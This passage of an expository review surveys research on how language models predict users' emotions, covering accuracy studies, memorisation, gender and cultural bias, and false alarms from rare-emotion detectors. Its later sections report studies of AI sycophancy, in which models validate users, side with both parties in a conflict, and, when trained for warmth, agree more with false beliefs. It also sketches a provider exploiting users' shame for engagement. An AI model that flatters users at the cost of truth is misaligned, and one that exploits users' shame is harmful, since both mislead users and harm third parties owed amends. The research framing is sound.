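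Here r₅ is the correlation between two groups of five, and r₁₀ is the expected correlation between two groups of ten. For the film clips, an r₅ of 0.62 gives an r₁₀ of about 0.77. A group of five should correlate with the average of ten other people at about √(0.62 × 0.77) = 0.69, slightly above the model's 0.65. For the silent clips, the group's figure is 0.84 and the model's is 0.79. By this rough calculation, GPT-4.1 was about as accurate as the average of three or four people. A perfect predictor would have reached just under 0.9 on the film clips and 0.94 on the silent ones.

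On the film clips, GPT-4.1 gave lower ratings than people did on 42 of the 48 scales, mainly where people reported only mild feelings. Suominen suggests this happened because the model received no cues such as music and tone of voice. An assistant that reads only text also lacks these cues, so it might notice a livid tenant but overlook one who is slightly hurt.

### Real stories from real people

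Oded and colleagues used recordings of people talking about their own complicated emotional experiences, which is closer to an assistant's situation than film clips are. Some of the 127 students who took part watched the videos, so they could use the speakers' faces, gestures and tone of voice. The others read transcripts. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, working from the transcripts alone, did at least as well as the students, both overall and on positive and negative emotions separately.

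Students who were given transcripts had the same information as the models, so any advantage for the models came from how they used the words. Even the students given videos, who had more information, did no better than the models. Oded and colleagues infer that words alone can be enough to judge emotion accurately, and that people may not make full use of them.

Effort could be another reason. Schlegel and colleagues note that people often perform below their best because of tiredness, mood or competing demands, and that they sometimes misread others' feelings on purpose. A student reading a series of strangers' stories may lose interest, while a model applies the same procedure to each one. The students' scores may therefore partly reflect how hard they tried, and a close friend of the speaker might do much better.

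Doing as well as students is also a modest standard. The viewers in Zaki and colleagues' experiment often misread the speakers, so a model could beat most strangers at this kind of task and still misjudge many people.

The choice of stories also affects which emotions a study covers. *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others’ Feelings?* (2019) describes a similar task, in which young women talked on video about experiences such as a fight with a parent or signs that a partner was cheating. Each then watched her own recording and rated ten emotions from 0 to 6, including anger, embarrassment and guilt but not shame. The researchers had asked for experiences that the speakers felt comfortable sharing, which probably ruled out the most shameful ones. Any study in which volunteers tell their stories on camera is likely to have the same gap.

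People telling such stories also often say how they felt. A model that reads "I was so angry with him" only has to recognise the feeling, whereas the tenant's message names no emotion. Judging a finished story also doesn't involve predicting how the speaker would react to a reply. Suominen's study is more relevant here, even though it used film clips, because GPT-4.1 had to predict how the clips would make viewers feel.

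Oded and colleagues raise privacy as a concern, and their result shows why. If transcripts are enough to estimate what users feel, a company can do so from chat logs, without a camera or microphone.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

Models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test and its answers were part of that text, a high score might show memory instead of understanding.

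The risk is greatest for the ratings of words and images. Ogg and colleagues used public collections from 1999 to 2017, so the ratings the models had to predict could have been in their training data. This is a reason to put less weight on the correlations of about 0.9.

Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the models' scores on the emotional intelligence tests. The questions for both tests in the first table are available online, but ChatGPT-4 scored only 72% on the test of emotion understanding, and it would have scored much higher if it had memorised the answers. The models also had a larger lead, 30 points, on a test of how people regulate their own emotions, whose questions are under copyright. If memorisation were the main cause, the largest leads would probably be on the tests that are easiest to find, though copyright doesn't keep a text out of training data and the tests differ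 in other ways.

Gandhi and colleagues generated new stories for their study, so the models can't have memorised them. But a language model wrote the text, and models may interpret such text more easily than text written by people.

Suominen's video results are the hardest to attribute to memory, because the human ratings of the clips had not been published when GPT-4.1 was tested. Some of the clips came from famous films, including *The Godfather* and *Forrest Gump*, and the model might have recognised the dialogue and drawn on what critics wrote about the scene. But it did better on the silent clips. Contamination may well have raised some scores in this field, but it is unlikely to explain all of the models' success.

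### Anger, disgust, guilt and shame

An average over dozens of emotions can hide failures on the few that matter most here. The evidence is best for anger and disgust. Ogg and colleagues' correlations of about 0.9 for words cover both. In Suominen's silent clips, disgust was the emotion GPT-4.1 predicted best, at 0.95. That was probably mostly physical disgust, since a silent clip of a few seconds can show something revolting far more easily than a betrayal. The result doesn't establish that a model can tell when a person will find someone's conduct disgusting.

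Ratings of contempt may contain little for a model to predict. When Suominen compared groups of five people who had watched the silent clips, the groups' ratings of contempt correlated at only 0.15, the lowest of any scale. Rozin and colleagues' students also seldom chose the word "contempt". If two groups of viewers barely agree on which clips arouse contempt, their average ratings are mostly noise, and even an excellent model would predict them badly.

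The evidence on guilt and shame is limited. Suominen's participants rated guilt, but viewers of a clip have usually done nothing to feel guilty about. A test of guilt needs people who believe they have harmed someone, like the players in Zhu and colleagues' shock experiment. Shame was not among Suominen's 48 scales or Ogg and colleagues' five emotions, and none of the four emotions discussed here was an option in Gandhi and colleagues' stories. Schlegel and colleagues scored each test as a whole rather than by emotion, and Oded and colleagues' separate result for negative emotions combines shame with anger, sadness and fear. A model's prediction that the tenant feels ashamed therefore has much less evidence behind it than a prediction that the tenant feels bad.

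Even so, a model that predicts typical reactions about as well as a few people can is already useful to anyone who sends the same message to many recipients. A property company with thousands of tenants in arrears could ask a model which of two draft reminders would make the average tenant angrier, and on present evidence the answer would often be right. Asking a model would also be cheaper than asking people. Suominen's human ratings cost over $3,000 and took 260 hours of people's time, while GPT-4.1's cost about $100. The thesis also mentions estimating customers' reactions to advertisements in advance. An assistant talking to one tenant has a harder task, because that tenant may not react as the average tenant does.

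## How well do they predict what a particular user feels?

Even a perfect forecast of the average reaction can be a poor guide to how one tenant will react.

Suppose many people rate how ashamed they would feel in many different situations. Some of the variation in their ratings comes from the situations, since getting caught stealing is more shameful than paying the rent late. The rest comes from differences between people and from noise, such as a rater's mood that day. If situations account for 40% of the variation and everything else for 60%, a model that predicts every situation's average exactly has a correlation of 1 with the averages. Its correlation with individual ratings is much lower:

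r = √(0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6)) = √0.4 ≈ 0.63

The square root appears because a squared correlation is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 10 and typically fall 2.5 points from the overall mean. Someone who knows nothing about the situation and always guesses that mean will typically miss by that much. The perfect predictor of averages will still miss by about 1.9 points (2.5 × √0.6).

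The 40% is invented but realistic. In Suominen's study, the choice of clip accounted for about 43% of the variation in a typical emotion's ratings for silent clips and 25% for film clips, as estimated from the agreement between groups of five viewers using the Spearman–Brown formula. A perfect forecast of the average would correlate with one viewer's ratings at about 0.66 for silent clips and 0.50 for film clips. To do better, a model needs information about the viewer. Running it many times won't provide that information, and Ogg and colleagues found that a model's answers vary less than people's do.

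### Comparing guesses with the writer's own labels

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well outsiders can tell what a writer meant to express. They collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 or chose "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

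| Who guessed | Share of guesses that were right (precision) | Share of the writer's emotions found (recall) | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the writer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the writer | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models identified more of the writers' emotions than similar people did, but their guesses were no more likely to be right. Writers labeled 6.3% of their posts neutral, while the models' majority vote labeled only 0.1% neutral.

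Scores for single emotions ran from about 0.2 to 0.6 for the models and from 0.1 to 0.5 for people. Anger, love and sadness were among the easier ones, and relief was among the hardest. The list included embarrassment and remorse but not shame or guilt. When Li and colleagues merged the labels into seven broad groups, the models' score rose only to 0.54, so confusion between similar words explains only some of the errors. Reviewers thought about 9% of the writers' labels clearly didn't fit the post.

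Newer models have done better on fuller accounts. For *CAREBench*, 1,000 people in the United States and Britain described a recent emotional event and labelled their own feelings. On negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.64 and 0.63 on a version of F1, compared with 0.56 for people who read the same accounts. The two models did worse than those readers on positive emotions. Disgust was the negative emotion that models most consistently got wrong. These scores aren't directly comparable with Li and colleagues', because the labels and texts differ. In both studies, however, the models recognised many feelings better than strangers did, but their answers still often differed from the person's own.

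A third test uses words that people chose freely. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts in which users wrote "I feel" followed by an emotion. Their benchmark, EXPRESS, covers 251 emotions. They blanked out the emotion words in about 33,700 posts and had 14 models fill them in. GPT-4o, the best of the chat models, gave the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts with their answers.

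Exact matching counts "furious" as an error if the writer chose "angry", though the two are close. Shu and colleagues therefore also converted each word into a profile of eight basic emotions plus positive and negative tone. GPT-4o's word had the same profile as the writer's in 39% of cases, or 44% with the examples. The strongest chat models overused "ashamed", while people more often wrote "embarrassed". This matters for moral emotions because a tenant who is merely embarrassed to ask for more time could get a reply meant for someone who feels like a failure.

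The researchers then took 213 posts where GPT-4o's word had a different profile from the writer's. Three specialists in emotion chose the word that fitted better, without knowing which was which. By majority vote they preferred the model's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times, though all three agreed on only 36% of the posts. So a guess can seem right to an expert and still differ from what the writer said. It might also seem right to the user, and a tenant who isn't sure what they feel could accept the word the assistant chose.

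People may be easier to read when the subject matters to them. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' labels against speakers' self-reports. Agreement on how pleasant or unpleasant people felt was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect, but rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker. Agreement on how activated people felt was close to zero. Late rent matters a great deal to the tenant, so an assistant can probably tell that they feel bad, but not whether they feel guilt, shame or anger.

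### Does knowing more about the person help?

Basic facts about the user improve predictions only slightly. When Li and colleagues told the models each writer's age group, gender and race, the improvement was statistically significant but too small to change the median score of 0.40.

Personality profiles have had mixed results. One part of *CAREBench* tested how well four small open models could reproduce the range of different readers' appraisals of the same event. Adding each reader's demographic details and personality scores clearly reduced one model's error, barely changed another's and increased it for the other two. Adding written explanations of how people saw the event reduced the error of all four.

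However, the explanation has to come from a person. When the researchers gave models the writer's own account of factors such as who was responsible and how certain the situation was, all six predicted the writer's appraisals better, though their predictions of emotion labels improved less consistently. When GPT-5.2 used an explanation it had generated itself, its score on negative emotions fell by 0.10. The generated explanations tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which may be part of the reason. An assistant would probably learn more by asking the tenant whose fault the late rent was than by reasoning at length about what the tenant must think.

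Extra text from the same person may not help either. Shu and colleagues gave GPT-4o either a section of a post, averaging 353 words, or the whole post, averaging 1,353. The model chose the writer's word 35% of the time in both cases.

Past examples help more when they include the person's own ratings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) used short essays and lists of feelings by American service workers, who also rated how pleasant they felt from 0 to 4. An open model, GPT-OSS 120B, was given 15 rated entries and predicted the ratings of other entries. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.63 when the examples came from various people and 0.65 when they came from the same person. The average error fell more noticeably, from 0.69 to 0.59 points. Perhaps the same person's examples mostly taught the model how that person used the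 scale.

When the task was to forecast the next change in someone's mood, using the text made the results worse. Forecasts from a simple formula that used only the person's last rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the actual changes in pleasantness. Adding a representation of the text reduced this to 0.43. The best system ignored the text, used recent ratings and a few learned numbers for each user, and reached 0.68. These forecasts did well partly because someone at the bottom of the scale can only stay there or go up. Still, an app that regularly asks users how they feel may forecast their moods better than one that only reads their messages.

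Personal knowledge also includes knowledge of someone's relationships. A mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" may be grieving or controlling, depending on their history. For *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 5,772 conversations between friends, relatives and partners, most of them built around a conflict. Each conversation had two backstories, one that made a chosen character look sympathetic and one that made the same character look bad. For 120 of these, 91 people read one version of the backstory and judged whether each remark would make the listener feel better, worse or the same.

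The backstory changed people's view of the characters considerably. With the unfavourable one, readers felt much less sympathy (a difference of 0.92 standard deviations) and found the character's way of communicating more problematic (0.55). Three models then predicted the readers' judgments of how each remark would make the listener feel. These are their F1 scores, out of 100, before and after they received the backstory:

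| Model | Sympathetic backstory | Unfavourable backstory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 → 55 | 59 → 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 → 55 | 58 → 61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58 → 59 | 61 → 48 |

Knowing the history helped two models slightly when it was unfavourable, and made Gemini much worse. The models also tended to overestimate how good a remark would make the listener feel, especially when the backstory was sympathetic. An assistant with that bias could approve a letter that the landlord finds insulting. No real listener took part in this study. A model wrote the conversations and strangers supplied the answers, so the scores measure agreement with outsiders who know the backstory. They don't measure whether a model can tell which words will hurt a particular person, which is harder.

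### Errors that follow gender and culture

When a model has little information about someone, it may rely on stereotypes. The resulting errors push predictions for a whole group in the same direction, so they don't cancel out across users.

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) took 7,586 events from ISEAR, an international survey from the 1990s in which people described times they had felt each of seven emotions. They told five models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, to answer as a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in each event. The models named anger 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and sadness 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. GPT-4 also named shame about twice as often for men as for women.

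This could have reflected a real difference, so the researchers compared the answers of one model, Llama 2 13B, with what the survey's respondents had reported. When the model answered as a man, it identified 93% of the events that had caused anger, but only 51% of its anger labels were right. When it answered as a woman, it identified 49% of those events. One woman had reported anger after "a serious argument with a dear person". A smaller Llama 2 model predicted anger for a man in that situation and sadness for a woman.

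These are old models, and the instruction to play a man or woman may have exaggerated the effect, but later work has found similar patterns. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) found that models linked anger and shame with men and sadness and fear with women, and attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific region. This might affect even users who don't state their gender, since Chen and colleagues showed that a chat model can represent it based on the conversation alone. A woman who writes about the friend who kept her rent money might then get sympathy for her sadness when she wanted help with a firm demand for repayment.

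Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, used 5,250 ISEAR events from 15 countries to compare the effects of the country of the person who described the event and the nationality they told the model to adopt. The person's country made a large difference, while the adopted nationality made little difference overall. GPT-4o named the reported emotion for 80% of events from Austria and Malawi but only 62% of those from China. Telling it to answer as a Chinese person raised the figure for Chinese events to 67%.

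Some of the errors on Chinese events changed the moral meaning of what had happened. One person reported shame at failing an exam through laziness, and the model usually predicted guilt. Another reported anger at being sexually assaulted on a bus while nobody helped, and the model predicted fear, sadness or shame. A reply based on such a prediction would offer comfort to someone who had good reason to be angry.

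Models also differ in which moral emotions they miss. The table shows how two of the six models did across all 15 countries:

| Reported emotion | GPT-4o: events found | GPT-4o: labels that were right | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: events found | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | 55% | 76% | 79% | 49% |
| Guilt | 81% | 70% | 47% | 78% |
| Anger | 50% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
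| Disgust | 57% | 88% | 42% | 90% |

GPT-4o found most of the guilt and missed much of the shame, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse. So the same message about late rent could lead one assistant to suggest an apology and another to offer reassurance. The survey is an imperfect standard because its respondents were students, the researchers used English translations, and the data have been public for years. It also required respondents to distinguish guilt from shame, which some people don't do. One respondent declined to describe a separate event for guilt because they saw very little difference between the two.

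There is less evidence on religion. Turdubaeva and Lee summarise a 2024 study in which models portrayed major Western religions with more nuance and often stigmatised Judaism and Islam. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that repeated misreadings of a group are an "emotional injustice", and that people who expect to be misread may start to censor what they express. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

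### Shame that people keep to themselves

Shame is also difficult to predict because people hide it. A tenant who is deeply ashamed may write a businesslike message that leaves out the embarrassing details. If a researcher later asks how they felt, they may say "stressed". Neither the message nor the label based on that answer then shows any shame, so a model that predicts no shame is wrongly scored as correct.

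Testing a model against users' self-reports can give an accurate model a low score. Suppose 100 users feel ashamed and only 40 admit it. A perfect detector would flag all 100, but the test would count 60 of those flags as mistakes. A cruder model that detected only open admissions of shame would get a perfect score, so developers who chose between the two by score would pick the cruder one.

We can't tell from existing data how large this problem is, because they leave out much of the shame that people hide. EXPRESS contains only feelings that people named in public, though usually under a pseudonym. ISEAR asked respondents to describe a time they had felt shame, and some replied that they never had. That may have been true, or they may have preferred not to say. Turdubaeva and Lee reasonably removed these answers, which described no event, but as a result nobody tested the models on the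 people least willing to admit shame.

In *CAREBench*, readers marked almost every emotion less often than the writers did, but guilt was one of the few they marked more often. Readers may have seen guilt that wasn't there, or some writers may have felt it and not said so, and the labels aren't enough to tell which.

### When the feeling is rare

Even a fairly accurate detector will be wrong about most of the users it flags if few users have the feeling it looks for. Suppose a general-purpose assistant receives 1,000 messages, each from a different user, and 50 of those users would feel ashamed if it asked a blunt question about their situation. A detector that catches 80% of these 50 users and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 would flag 40 users correctly and 95 wrongly.

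| | Would feel ashamed | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | **50** | **950** | **1,000** |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are right. The detector classifies 89.5% of messages correctly, but one that never flagged anyone would classify 95% correctly. For at least half of the flags to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about 4% of users who wouldn't feel ashamed.

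How often a flag is right depends as much on how common shame is among the users as on the detector. If half the users of a debt-advice service felt ashamed, the same detector would produce 400 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of its flags would be right. A company that tests a detector on people in debt and then uses it on everyone should expect far more false alarms.

The harm from wrongly flagging an emotion depends on what the assistant does next. If it only softens its wording, the harm may be small. But telling a tenant they needn't feel ashamed can be patronising, and it suggests that other people might think they should. If the assistant avoids a painful subject, the tenant might not learn that the landlord can start eviction proceedings. If it stores the flag, it may later treat a passing worry, or its own mistake, as a fact about the person.

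A simple rule shows when acting on a flag is worthwhile:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the flag is right, B is the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and C is the loss from acting on a false one, which should include any harm to the tenant. With 40 correct flags for every 95 false ones, acting is worthwhile only if C is less than about 0.42 of B. If missing the eviction warning would hurt a tenant who isn't ashamed as much as tactful silence would help one who is, C is too large, and the adviser should ask the tenant instead of relying on the flag.

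A provider seeking engagement may weigh correct and incorrect flags differently. Suppose a message that exploits shame earns the provider $1 from each flagged user who feels ashamed and loses it 10 cents from each who doesn't. The provider earns $40 and loses $9.50 on the 135 flags, making $30.50 even though 70% of the flags are wrong. This calculation leaves out any harm to users that doesn't reduce the provider's income, including harm to the 40 users the detector flagged correctly.

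## Does anticipating anger and shame make an assistant more considerate?

Suppose a tenant who lent out their rent money asks an assistant to write a letter about the overdue rent. The assistant needs to know how much is overdue and when the tenant can pay. If it correctly expects "Why did you lend out your rent money?" to shame the tenant, it can instead ask "What could you pay this week?", which doesn't make the tenant defend the loan. Similarly, asking a patient "How many doses did you miss this week?" can sound less accusatory than "Why aren't you taking your medicine?" because it treats missed doses as ordinary.

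Predicting anger or shame can also help an assistant deliver bad news. If the landlord could soon start eviction proceedings, the assistant can say so plainly near the start, along with the relevant date and what the tenant can do before then. It can leave out any remark about managing money better, which would shame the tenant without adding information.

The assistant can consider other people's feelings too. If the tenant's draft spends four paragraphs on the friend's betrayal, the assistant can warn that the landlord may see this as an excuse and get angry. It won't always notice this, because models tend to overestimate how good a remark will make its listener feel, as Shen and colleagues found. If the tenant is quarrelling with the friend, the assistant can help write a message that gives the amount, the promised date and a new deadline, without calling the friend a thief.

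In all these cases, the prediction changes how the assistant says things, but the tenant still learns every fact relevant to the decision. It is hard to tell how often assistants do this, partly because most studies measure how empathic a reply seems to readers.

### Replies that seem empathic

Models can judge empathic wording about as reliably as experts can. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 text conversations in which one speaker described a problem and the other offered support. Three experts, a group of online workers and three models rated them using four schemes with 21 questions in all. Three of the schemes came from earlier papers, and the researchers introduced the fourth themselves. The questions included how far the supporter validated the other speaker's emotions and whether they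 gave advice nobody had asked for. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

κ weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The median κ was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Online workers were less reliable than the models.

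Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text. Their κ was 0.69 for unrequested advice but only 0.43 for whether the supporter had demonstrated understanding. All the raters were outside observers, and one scheme asked them how much a reply would make the person feel understood. They could only guess, and the person who received the reply might have disagreed.

Readers often prefer models' replies to people's. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three universities, used 300 emotional-support conversations. Three people and 16 models each wrote the supporter's next message, and raters compared pairs of messages without knowing who had written them. When a model's message was paired with a person's, raters chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and the rest were ties. Hippocratic AI had a stake in the results, and its own model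 ranked second.

The best models no longer outperformed people in 20 conversations where the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resistant to help. Human supporters more often named the tension or set a limit, while models tended to keep reassuring and suggesting solutions. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that assistants are worse at supporting angry users than sad ones.

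The raters also didn't know who wrote the replies, whereas someone using an assistant usually knows that a machine is replying. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people to test whether this matters. AI wrote every reply to participants' emotional situations, but the researchers labelled some as written by a person. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive than the others, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care. Participants who suspected that AI had helped write a reply labelled as human valued it less.

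An assistant may therefore gain little from telling the tenant "I feel your pain". The landlord may also value the tenant's letter of apology less if they suspect that AI wrote it, though Rubin and colleagues studied support and not apologies.

### Teaching people to be supportive

One way to avoid this problem is for the model to coach a person, who then does the talking. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people each hold three conversations with a model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. After a conversation, some participants got personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched two short training videos, some got both, and a control group got neither.

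Another model scored the participants' messages. It added points for encouraging the partner to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding, and subtracted points for unrequested advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself. Scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations with the coach, 0.55 with the videos and 1.26 with both. The coach produced a reliable improvement in 21.6% of participants, compared with 2.9% in the control group. Participants rarely copied its suggested phrases in full.

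To find out whether people would notice the difference, the researchers asked 150 others to choose the more empathic of two conversations. The coach's average effect was about 2.9 points on the scoring scale, and the paper estimates that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time. That estimate looks a little high, because the paper's fitted probabilities are 51% for a one-point difference and 65% for a five-point difference, which implies about 58% for 2.9 points.

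Participants' ratings of their own empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores for expressing it. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated only 9% that highly. Many people who care about a friend may not know what to say, and a coach could help with that. This experiment can't show that the friend would feel better, because the partner was a model with no real troubles.

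The scoring rules could also discourage assistants from giving useful warnings. The tenant asked for help with a letter, so a warning about eviction would count as unrequested advice and lower the score on the coaching scale. *HEART*'s rubric, by contrast, gives credit for a concrete next step. An assistant tuned to the coaching scale could listen well but fail to warn the tenant, who might then miss a court date.

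In their study of raters, Kumar and colleagues cite research in which people became less anxious and depressed after using a model designed for therapy. But a therapy model differs from a general assistant in many ways besides how it handles predicted feelings. *HEART* points out that an awkward reply that states a hard truth may help more than a pleasant one, which may change nothing.

### When tact turns into agreement

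Suppose an assistant picks its reply by weighing how useful it is against how much distress it will cause:

score = usefulness − λ × predicted distress

The weight λ sets how much the assistant avoids upsetting the user. Here are three possible replies to the tenant, with invented ratings out of 10:

| Reply | Usefulness | Distress | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You were irresponsible, and your landlord could evict you." | 8 | 7 | 1 | −6 |
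| "Your friend let you down. Your landlord could still evict you, so write today." | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "This is your friend's fault. Your landlord will understand." | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With λ at 1, the assistant gives the kind and truthful reply. Above about 1.67 it switches to the excuse, even though its predictions about the tenant's feelings haven't changed. Better predictions wouldn't fix this, because the excuse really is the least upsetting reply.

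A different penalty would favor the kind and truthful reply. Hearing about a possible eviction is upsetting however gently the assistant puts it, so suppose that 4 points of distress come from the news itself. If the assistant counts only distress beyond that, the insulting reply scores 8 − 3λ, the kind and truthful one scores 8, and the excuse scores 3. The truthful reply then scores highest at any positive λ. But the assistant has to work out how much of the distress is avoidable.

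Developers don't usually write such a formula, but training on users' approval can have a similar effect. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or excuse the user at the expense of truth or good advice. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure a social form of sycophancy using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. A model can protect a user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them.

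The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and compared the replies with human ones:

| What the reply does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

On average, models protected the user's face 45 percentage points more often than people did. Some of this gap may be harmless or even welcome, because many of the human replies were popular Reddit comments, which can be brusque. Cheng and colleagues also accept that validation sometimes comforts people without misleading them.

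Another of their more worrying tests used 1,591 conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases where the forum had decided that the poster was not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side, and the models judged both versions. In 48% of cases, they told each person that they weren't in the wrong. Some of these verdicts may have been reasonable, since a story told from the wrongdoer's side can omit or soften the worst details. Still, if the tenant and the friend each consulted such an assistant, both could return to the quarrel with a verdict in their favour.

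These models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found less of this two-sided agreement in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such replies change what people think and intend. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

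Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States followed. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a model for eight rounds. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

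| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. The approving replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which may partly explain the difference.

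People rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. Attributing a reply to AI lowered these ratings but did not significantly change its effect on judgment or willingness to repair. Together with Rubin and colleagues' results, this suggests that knowing a machine wrote a reply makes it less comforting but does not reduce its influence on people's judgment.

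The main weakness is that the experiments compared two opposed chat models and had no neutral condition. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title, reports that the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the disapproving model pushing people towards an apology. The researchers also chose ambiguous types of conflict for the chats, so some participants who became less sure they were right may have been right.

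This matters less for the imagined conflicts, since the forum had already blamed the poster. The preprint also says the repair score is based on whether participants thought they "should apologize", should do something to make it better, and should change something about themselves. These are intentions measured minutes after the reply, and nobody checked whether participants later contacted the other person. The results are good evidence that approval makes people more confident that they are right, but weaker evidence about how many real apologies it prevents.

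### Warmth and wrong answers

In the first experiment in the table, making a reply friendlier did not significantly change its effect on judgment or willingness to repair. The effect depended on whether the reply approved of the person's actions. An assistant can apparently be warm while telling the tenant they should have written sooner.

Training a model to be warm is riskier, because it can change what the model says as well as how it says it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the AI's replies in real conversations to make them warmer, then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and the warm models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

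The models trained for warmth gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.43 percentage points in the main analysis, though the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat. Such a model may be more likely to agree with a dejected tenant who writes, "I'm pretty sure they can't evict me for this", and is mistaken.

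Training alone probably did not cause the problem. When the researchers trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. To find it, they would need to test the model on messages that combine feelings with mistaken beliefs.

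Anger did not significantly change the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test shame or guilt, which may affect warm models as sadness does, because reassurance is a natural reply to all three.

### What guilt does for other people

Excusing someone is most harmful when their guilt would have led them to make amends, because amends usually benefit someone else. If the tenant feels guilty enough to write today, the landlord learns of the problem, gets a date for payment and may be able to warn the bank. If an assistant talks the tenant out of the guilt, the landlord loses these benefits despite never having used the assistant. Ifländer and colleagues count such third-party harms among the risks that user-focused tests tend to miss.

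The formula that Zhu and colleagues fitted to people's payments in the shock game suggests how an excuse might work. In the earlier example, sharing the blame with one other person cut the payment from 9 tokens to 5. An assistant that persuades the tenant to see the friend as equally responsible has the same effect. Persuading the tenant that the harm was only half as bad would also reduce the payment to 5, though in both cases the victim's loss stays the same.

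The friend is to blame for not repaying the loan, but the tenant still owes the rent and let three weeks go by without writing. An accurate reply would distinguish the friend's fault from the tenant's responsibilities, while a sycophantic one would use the friend's fault to excuse both the unpaid rent and the silence.

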